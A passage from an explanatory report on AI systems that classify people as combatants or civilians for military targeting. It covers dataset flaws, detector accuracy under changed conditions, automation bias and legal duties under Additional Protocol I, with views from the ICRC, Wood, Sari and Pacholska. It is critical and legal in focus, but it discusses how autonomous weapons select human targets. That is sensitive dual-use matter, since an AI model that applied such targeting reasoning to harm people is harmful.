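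A signal broadcast by a hospital avoids most of the problems of judging people by their looks, but it depends on trust. An army could broadcast the same signal from an ammunition store, and an attacker could jam it. Hinck and colleagues propose digital certificates that a neutral authority could issue and revoke, much as trusted organisations certify websites.

### Datasets that label soldiers and civilians

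Several public datasets label soldiers, but many have no civilians for comparison. *Military-Labeled CLIP Crops*, cropped from American military photographs, has 3,111 pictures of soldiers among its 4,844 items and no class for civilians. A classifier limited to these classes could not correctly label a civilian. The weapon dataset in *Confidence Aware SSD Ensemble with Weighted Boxes Fusion for Weapon Detection* (2025) has 15,251 images with labels for guns, heavy weapons and knives, but not for whether the person holding them is a combatant or a civilian.

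Shatnawi (2026), *A Multi-Class UAV Military Object Detection Dataset*, does include both soldiers and civilians. Real drone images of soldiers were scarce, so the developer took images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where characters can be dressed in military gear. All 982 base images of soldiers came from the game, according to an earlier version, Shatnawi (2025), *Military objects in military environments*. The 2,644 images of civilians come from public collections of pedestrian images. A detector trained on the dataset reached an mAP of 89.6% across soldiers, people, tanks and drones.

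This design encourages shortcut learning, because a network could separate the two groups by telling game graphics from photographs, without learning anything about uniforms. A simple check would be to run the detector on civilians from the game and on photographs of real soldiers. If it labelled the game's civilians as soldiers, the shortcut would be the likely reason. The dataset's instructions also specify civilians who look distinct from the soldiers, which leaves out the hardest cases, such as fighters in jeans and civilians in surplus army jackets.

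In *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026) trained a YOLOv8 detector on a public set of 26,315 images with 12 classes. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, its average precision was 94.3 for soldiers, 93.5 for camouflaged soldiers and 87.2 for civilians. Only trenches scored lower than civilians. The training and test images came from the same dataset, so these scores are not evidence of how accurate the detector would be in a new place. The paper describes a split of 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, but its image counts work out to about 84%, 11% and 5%.

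Even a reliable average precision would not show how often the detector mistakes a civilian for a soldier. That mistake counts as a missed civilian and a false soldier. Overlooking the civilian and labeling a rock as a soldier counts as the same two errors, but is far less dangerous for that civilian. A confusion matrix, which counts how often each true class receives each label, would separate the two cases.

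### DARPA's search for hostile intent

The American military research agency DARPA tried to use more than people's appearance to tell who was hostile. Its Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy programme, described in DARPA's *URSA*, aimed to identify hostile people in cities before American troops met them. Humans would still make the final decision. Four companies worked on the first phase, according to Williams (2019), in *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?*. The programme's manager, Philip Root, told Defense One that it had involved ethics advisers from the start and that it should allow non-combatants to move out of the way (*Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project*, 2019).

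The programme's main idea was to test how people react. Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018) explains that the system would measure people's responses to natural or artificial stimuli to help work out their intent. For example, a drone might broadcast an order to leave the street.

This could add information that no image contains. Suppose that 95% of civilians obey the order but only 40% of combatants do. In the city where 2% of 1,000 people are combatants, 12 combatants and 49 civilians stay behind, so combatants make up about 20% of the people under suspicion, up from 2%. If the classifier then checks those who stay, and its errors are unrelated to who obeys, about 92% of the people it flags are combatants.

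That last assumption is doubtful. Someone who is deaf, does not speak the language or is too frightened to move may stay behind and behave in ways that the classifier treats as suspicious. Fighters would soon learn to obey the order, and obedience would then no longer indicate a civilian. This is another case of concept shift, caused here by people adapting to the system.

DARPA's description of the programme contains no accuracy results. Published field measurements of how well any system tells combatants from civilians are hard to find, if they exist. The STORE trial on military footage did not test this, and the public figures for Maven do not separate the two groups.

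### Comparison with human soldiers

Soldiers misidentify people too, as the Kabul drone strike of August 2021 showed, so a classifier that makes many errors might still make fewer than soldiers do. Time pressure is one cause of human errors. iHLS's *Tough Dilemma of Urban Warfare* describes soldiers at a checkpoint who have 15 seconds to judge whether an approaching van holds explosives or children.

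People can also make biased errors when judging who is a threat. Correll, Park and colleagues (2002), in *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, asked American students to play a video game in which they had to shoot armed men and spare unarmed ones. Under time pressure, the students shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. The players were students who only had to recognise a gun, so the experiment does not provide an error rate for soldiers judging who is a combatant.

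Bloomberg's comparison of Maven with military analysts concerns tanks, so it doesn't provide a human error rate for telling combatants from civilians. Without one, the claim that machines already do this better than soldiers has no more support than the claim that they do it worse.

A fair comparison would give analysts and the classifier the same scenes, with the true status of everyone in them established from evidence other than the analysts' own labels. Measured against those labels, the analysts would score 100% by definition, and a classifier that corrected their mistakes would be marked wrong. Using actors with assigned roles would make everyone's true status known, though the actors might not behave like people in a war. The scenes would also need a realistic share of combatants and the light, weather and clothing of the place where the classifier will be used. The results would have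 to report both how often civilians were mistaken for combatants and how often combatants were mistaken for civilians.

A soldier on patrol can wait, ask a question or walk round to the other side of a vehicle, so a test on single images would understate what soldiers can do. A test with no time limit would overstate what they can do at a checkpoint, where time is short.

Where software only advises, the test should also compare people working alone with people using the software. SIPRI warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, and of reviewers approving that output without properly checking it. An accurate analyst could therefore do worse with a fairly accurate classifier than without one.

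Finally, the number of civilians an army wrongly flags depends on how many it checks as well as its error rate. Suppose soldiers check 1,000 civilians a day and wrongly flag 4% of them, or 40 people. A classifier that wrongly flags only 2% but screens 10,000 a day would flag 200. Its errors are also more likely to repeat. Different soldiers may judge the same man differently, but if the classifier wrongly flags him, every drone running it is likely to make the same mistake about anyone dressed like him.

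## What the law of armed conflict asks of a detector whose accuracy varies

The law of armed conflict sets no maximum error rate for a detector or classifier. Its duties fall on states and on the people who plan and order attacks. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The treaty does not mention software, but a commander who follows it has to judge who is in view and who might be harmed. A detector with unknown accuracy makes both judgements less reliable.

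To check the rules and the arguments about them against a single case, suppose an army tests an armed drone by day in open desert. The drone detects people, classifies them as fighters or civilians by their uniforms and rifles, and can fire without further approval. The army's lawyers approve the drone. A year later, the army moves it, unchanged, to a city and flies it at night. In the worked example with 1,000 people, a change of this kind cut the share of correct flags from 92% to 19%.

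### The rules and whom they bind

Some of the Protocol's rules are also customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty, such as the United States. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reissued in March 2026, pairs the treaty's articles with the numbered rules in the ICRC's study of customary law.

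| Rule | Protocol I | Customary rule | What a loss of accuracy affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only combatants and military objectives (distinction) | Article 48 | 1 and 7 | How often the drone selects a civilian |
| In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian | Article 50 | 6, in a weaker form | How much doubt a given score leaves |
| Make no indiscriminate attacks | Article 51 | 11 to 13 | Whether the user can direct the drone and limit its effects |
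| Cause no civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain (proportionality) | Articles 51 and 57 | 14 | The count of civilians near a target |
| Take all feasible precautions, including verifying the target | Article 57 | 15 to 21 | How far a detection can serve as verification |
| Review new weapons | Article 36 | None | Which conditions the approval covers |

An attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, or if it uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Under the Protocol, a person is presumed to be a civilian in cases of doubt. Under customary law, as the ICRC describes it, the attacker must assess whether there are enough indications to justify an attack. Only parties to the Protocol have a treaty duty to review new weapons, but customary law forbids all states from using weapons that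 are indiscriminate by nature, so states outside the Protocol also need to know what their drones can tell apart.

### What an approval covers

Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. According to the ICRC, the reviewer must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected circumstances of use. If the drone's reviewers had accuracy figures only from the desert by day, their approval is poor evidence that using the drone in a city at night is lawful.

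It is less clear whether moving the drone from the desert to the city requires a new review. According to the ICRC, a weapon needs one when a modification alters its function or effects, for example when machine learning changes how it selects targets. The drone runs the same software in both places, so on a narrow reading it has not been modified, even though its error rates may have changed more than they would after a software update.

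Fine-tuning the drone on images of the city would clearly count as a modification. An army that retrained its drone overnight, as American companies retrained Maven's algorithms for Ukraine, could need a new review every morning. The narrow reading thus puts a heavier burden on an army that retrains its drone than on one that leaves it unchanged. Reviewers could avoid this by limiting their approval to the conditions of the tests, such as daylight, open ground and people at least 50 pixels tall. Any use outside those limits would then need a new review, whether or not the software had changed.

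### How much doubt a score leaves

States disagree about how much doubt should stop an attack (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Britain gives a person the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. Norway requires that the person is more likely than not a lawful target, while France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief and rules out mere speculation. Sari doubts that any fixed level is right, because the certainty needed depends on the military gain and on the harm a mistake would do.

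Of these standards, only Norway's translates readily into a number, a probability above 50%. Suppose the drone fires at people whom its classifier scores at 0.9, and that in the desert 90% of such people were fighters. In a city where fighters are ten times rarer relative to the civilians who resemble them, 47% of people with that score would be fighters. An attack on one of them would have met the Norwegian standard in the desert but would fail it in the city. Even if darkness did not further distort the scores, the army would have to raise the threshold to about 0.99 to get back to 90%, and few fighters might score that high.

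### What a commander has to know

Article 57 requires the people who plan or order an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal category, and confirming that the person in view is the one about to be attacked. A detector's accuracy figures are part of the second task. The July 2023 edition of the American *Law of War Manual* lists feasible precautions, the first of which is to review the accuracy and reliability of the supporting information.

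The ICRC holds that a user must understand whether the time of day or the weather might affect how the weapon's sensors and algorithms perform. In its view, activating a weapon without knowing which objects could trigger a strike would be an indiscriminate attack. A commander who knows only that the drone was "92% accurate" does not know how the time of day or the weather might affect it. The commander would also need to know the lighting, distances and operating threshold used in the test, and what share of the people in it were fighters.

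"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military circumstances. With a few days to spare, the army could fly the drone unarmed over the city at night and have analysts mark the people in its images. A sample of several hundred people would give a usable estimate of the detector's recall. The same flights would not measure the classifier's errors, because the analysts would not know who was a fighter. The duty to do everything feasible can require this local test of how well the drone finds people, but the army can do much less to check how well it tells fighters from civilians. If the enemy were about to overrun a position, even the local test might not be feasible.

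These duties also apply when software only supports a human decision. The ICRC's paper does not cover decision-support systems, but an officer who approves an attack based on a detector's output still has to verify the target.

### The Red Cross and the case for a ban

The treaty the ICRC wants would ban using the drone in the desert as well as the city. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. They could operate only where no civilians are present, for a limited time and in a limited area, and under human supervision.

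The argument is that users must judge in advance whether every strike the drone could make before it is switched off would be lawful, because they switch it on without knowing whom it will strike, or where or when. That may be possible for enemy radars, which remain military objects throughout, but people's status is less stable and often depends on their motives. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected, but one who does it to help the enemy is a lawful target during the theft. A white flag is also ambiguous, because some states treat it as an offer to surrender and others as a request to talk.

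The ICRC also argues from precedent. States restricted landmines in 1980 and again in 1996, and most banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, after mines had caused great harm. States banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and that ban has worked better.

Where accuracy varies, a ban has the advantage that nobody has to estimate the drone's error rate in a city with no labelled images. But it would also rule out the drone in empty desert, where every person in view might be a uniformed soldier. The ICRC can reply that soldiers surrender and fall wounded in deserts too. A more serious gap is that the ban would not cover a drone whose operator approves each strike, because that drone would not count as autonomous. An operator who approves a target every few seconds could miss most of the classifier's errors.

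### Wood's defence of autonomous weapons

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the principle of distinction governs attacks rather than weapons, and that critics have misread the law. A bomb cannot distinguish a soldier from a cleaner, yet a commander may lawfully drop it on a military objective if the expected civilian harm is not excessive and cannot feasibly be reduced. Wood sees no reason to hold a drone to a higher standard.

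Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. He assumes its military value would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An autonomous drone would kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Since the law requires attackers to minimise civilian harm, he concludes that the commander must use the drone.

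An obvious objection is that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, while the drone selects them as targets. Wood replies that the commander aims both weapons at the command centre and that the drone, as a machine, makes no choices of its own.

If the example's estimate of three to five deaths came from tests in better light, the true number might be eight or ten. The drone would still kill no more civilians than the bomb, provided it stayed inside the building. But darkness could also make the drone miss soldiers. It would then achieve less than the bomb, and the commander could no longer treat the two as equally effective ways to destroy the command centre.

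In the city's streets, no building limits the harm, and the commander may not have aimed the drone at any single military objective, so Wood's reply to the objection is weaker there. He accepts that a weapon without limits of time and area could be a grave risk, and that a commander must ask what it does reliably, what it does poorly and when it is likely to hit civilians. For the drone in the test case, the commander can answer these questions only for the desert by day, so Wood's own standard does not support using it in the city. He would allow its use if tests there gave good enough answers, whereas the ICRC's treaty would still forbid it.

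Wood also states that machines can already recognise an enemy uniform about as well as a soldier could in a similar situation. The works he cites for this date from 2016 and 2020, and public field measurements to support it are hard to find. Where fighters wear no uniform, he suggests that a weapon should hold fire until someone takes a direct part in the fighting, for example by aiming a gun at soldiers. This rule is cautious, but with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a one-metre rifle 100 metres away is at most 10 pixels long in the image. At night the drone might be unable to tell whether the object was a rifle or whether the person was aiming it.

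### Sari on verification in stages

Sari disagrees with the ICRC about when verification happens. The duty to verify concerns the particular person the weapon is about to strike, and nobody knows at launch who that will be, so the user cannot complete verification when switching the weapon on. People can define the category of target and the required certainty beforehand, but the weapon, or a person watching through its camera, has to verify the individual target.

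On this view, the law allows a machine to do part of the verification if it does so well enough. Sari argues that a machine could sometimes do all of it, for example when waiting for a human would forfeit the entire military advantage and the risk to civilians does not outweigh that loss. But where people can feasibly check a target and would do so with more certainty, the duty to do everything feasible requires a human check, other things being equal.

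Sari compares two types of weapon, modelled on real Israeli systems. The Harpy circles over an area and dives onto enemy radars. It recognises them by their emissions, which also define the category of target. The SPICE-250, a guided munition, recognises targets by visual features learned from examples. Those features are only proxies for the legally relevant facts, so the weapon's reliability depends on how closely the features correspond to those facts.

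The drone in the test case resembles the SPICE-250. Its network uses a uniform and a rifle as proxies for membership of an armed force, and it may also have learned to associate fighters with dark shapes on pale sand. Both associations can fail in the city, because civilians carry rifles there and the background is no longer sand.

Sari also argues that a weapon can comply with the presumption of civilian status by holding fire whenever its confidence is below a set level. This works only if the weapon's confidence falls when its accuracy does. In the US Air Force's missile test, the program's confidence stayed high when its accuracy fell, and a drone with the same fault would rarely hold fire.

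Sari describes three ways to handle the duties that remain after launch. The weapon can send images to a person who makes the judgement, it can assess the expected civilian harm itself, or it can break off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk. Almost nobody thinks current systems can make the proportionality judgement themselves. Breaking off is safer in principle, but it depends on recall, since a drone that fails to detect the civilians beside a target will continue the attack. A human reviewer can reject a wrongly flagged person, but the detector's output does not show the civilians it missed.

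### Pacholska on mistakes and state responsibility

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, considers what follows when such a weapon kills civilians by mistake. In her scenario, an automated system guards a military base near the front. After dark, villagers carrying machetes flee across the fields from an armed group and ignore the base's warnings. The system flags the villagers as a threat. In one version, the commander orders the system to fire after human sentries check and confirm that the villagers look hostile. In the other, the system fires without human input.

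Pacholska argues that in the first version, the attack did not breach the principle of distinction if the commander took every feasible precaution and made an honest and reasonable mistake. She cites a 2005 decision of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission and a 2017 British judgment. But there is little case law, and some scholars hold that any attack on civilians breaches the rule whatever the attacker believed. In the second version, the army did not do everything feasible to verify the target, so the state is responsible. The wrongful act is the commander's decision to use the weapon, and nobody has to prove that the commander or the state intended the harm.

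Whether a mistake was reasonable would depend largely on what the commander knew about the drone's tests. A commander who knew that all the figures came from daytime tests in the desert could hardly call it reasonable to rely on them in a city at night. If the test report gave only "92% accurate", the commander's mistake might be excusable. Those who wrote or approved the report would then be at fault, and Pacholska notes that a state can in some conditions be responsible under Article 36 for overlooking a flaw in a weapon's design. Asking sentries to confirm what the classifier detects would help less than it seems to, because darkness can mislead them too.

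Pacholska thinks it may be unfair to discipline a commander when a complex weapon has passed its review and then malfunctions in a situation like those it was tested in. That defence is not available for the drone, because the army has moved it to a very different situation. She also leaves open whether bad information from an AI system is a mistake of fact or a technical error, which the law has traditionally not treated as a breach. A loss of accuracy in a new city is hard to classify as a technical error, since the software is working as its developers built it.

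### American policy and the United Nations talks

Sari cites two American policy documents from 2023, among others. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued that January, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The July edition of the *Law of War Manual* adds that being a male of military age is not by itself a sufficient basis for attacking someone. An American commander in late 2026 may be working under newer testing rules.

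A group of government experts has been drafting rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The group's June 2026 draft calls for human judgement and control suited to the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. Sari points out that the draft does not specify which parts of target selection a machine may perform. It would therefore not settle how much human checking the drone needs in the city.

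Supporters of a treaty hoped that the convention's review conference in November 2026 would open formal negotiations. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), but decisions require consensus. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition.

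The experts will continue drafting until 2028, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The conference left it to them to recommend whether the text should be legally binding.
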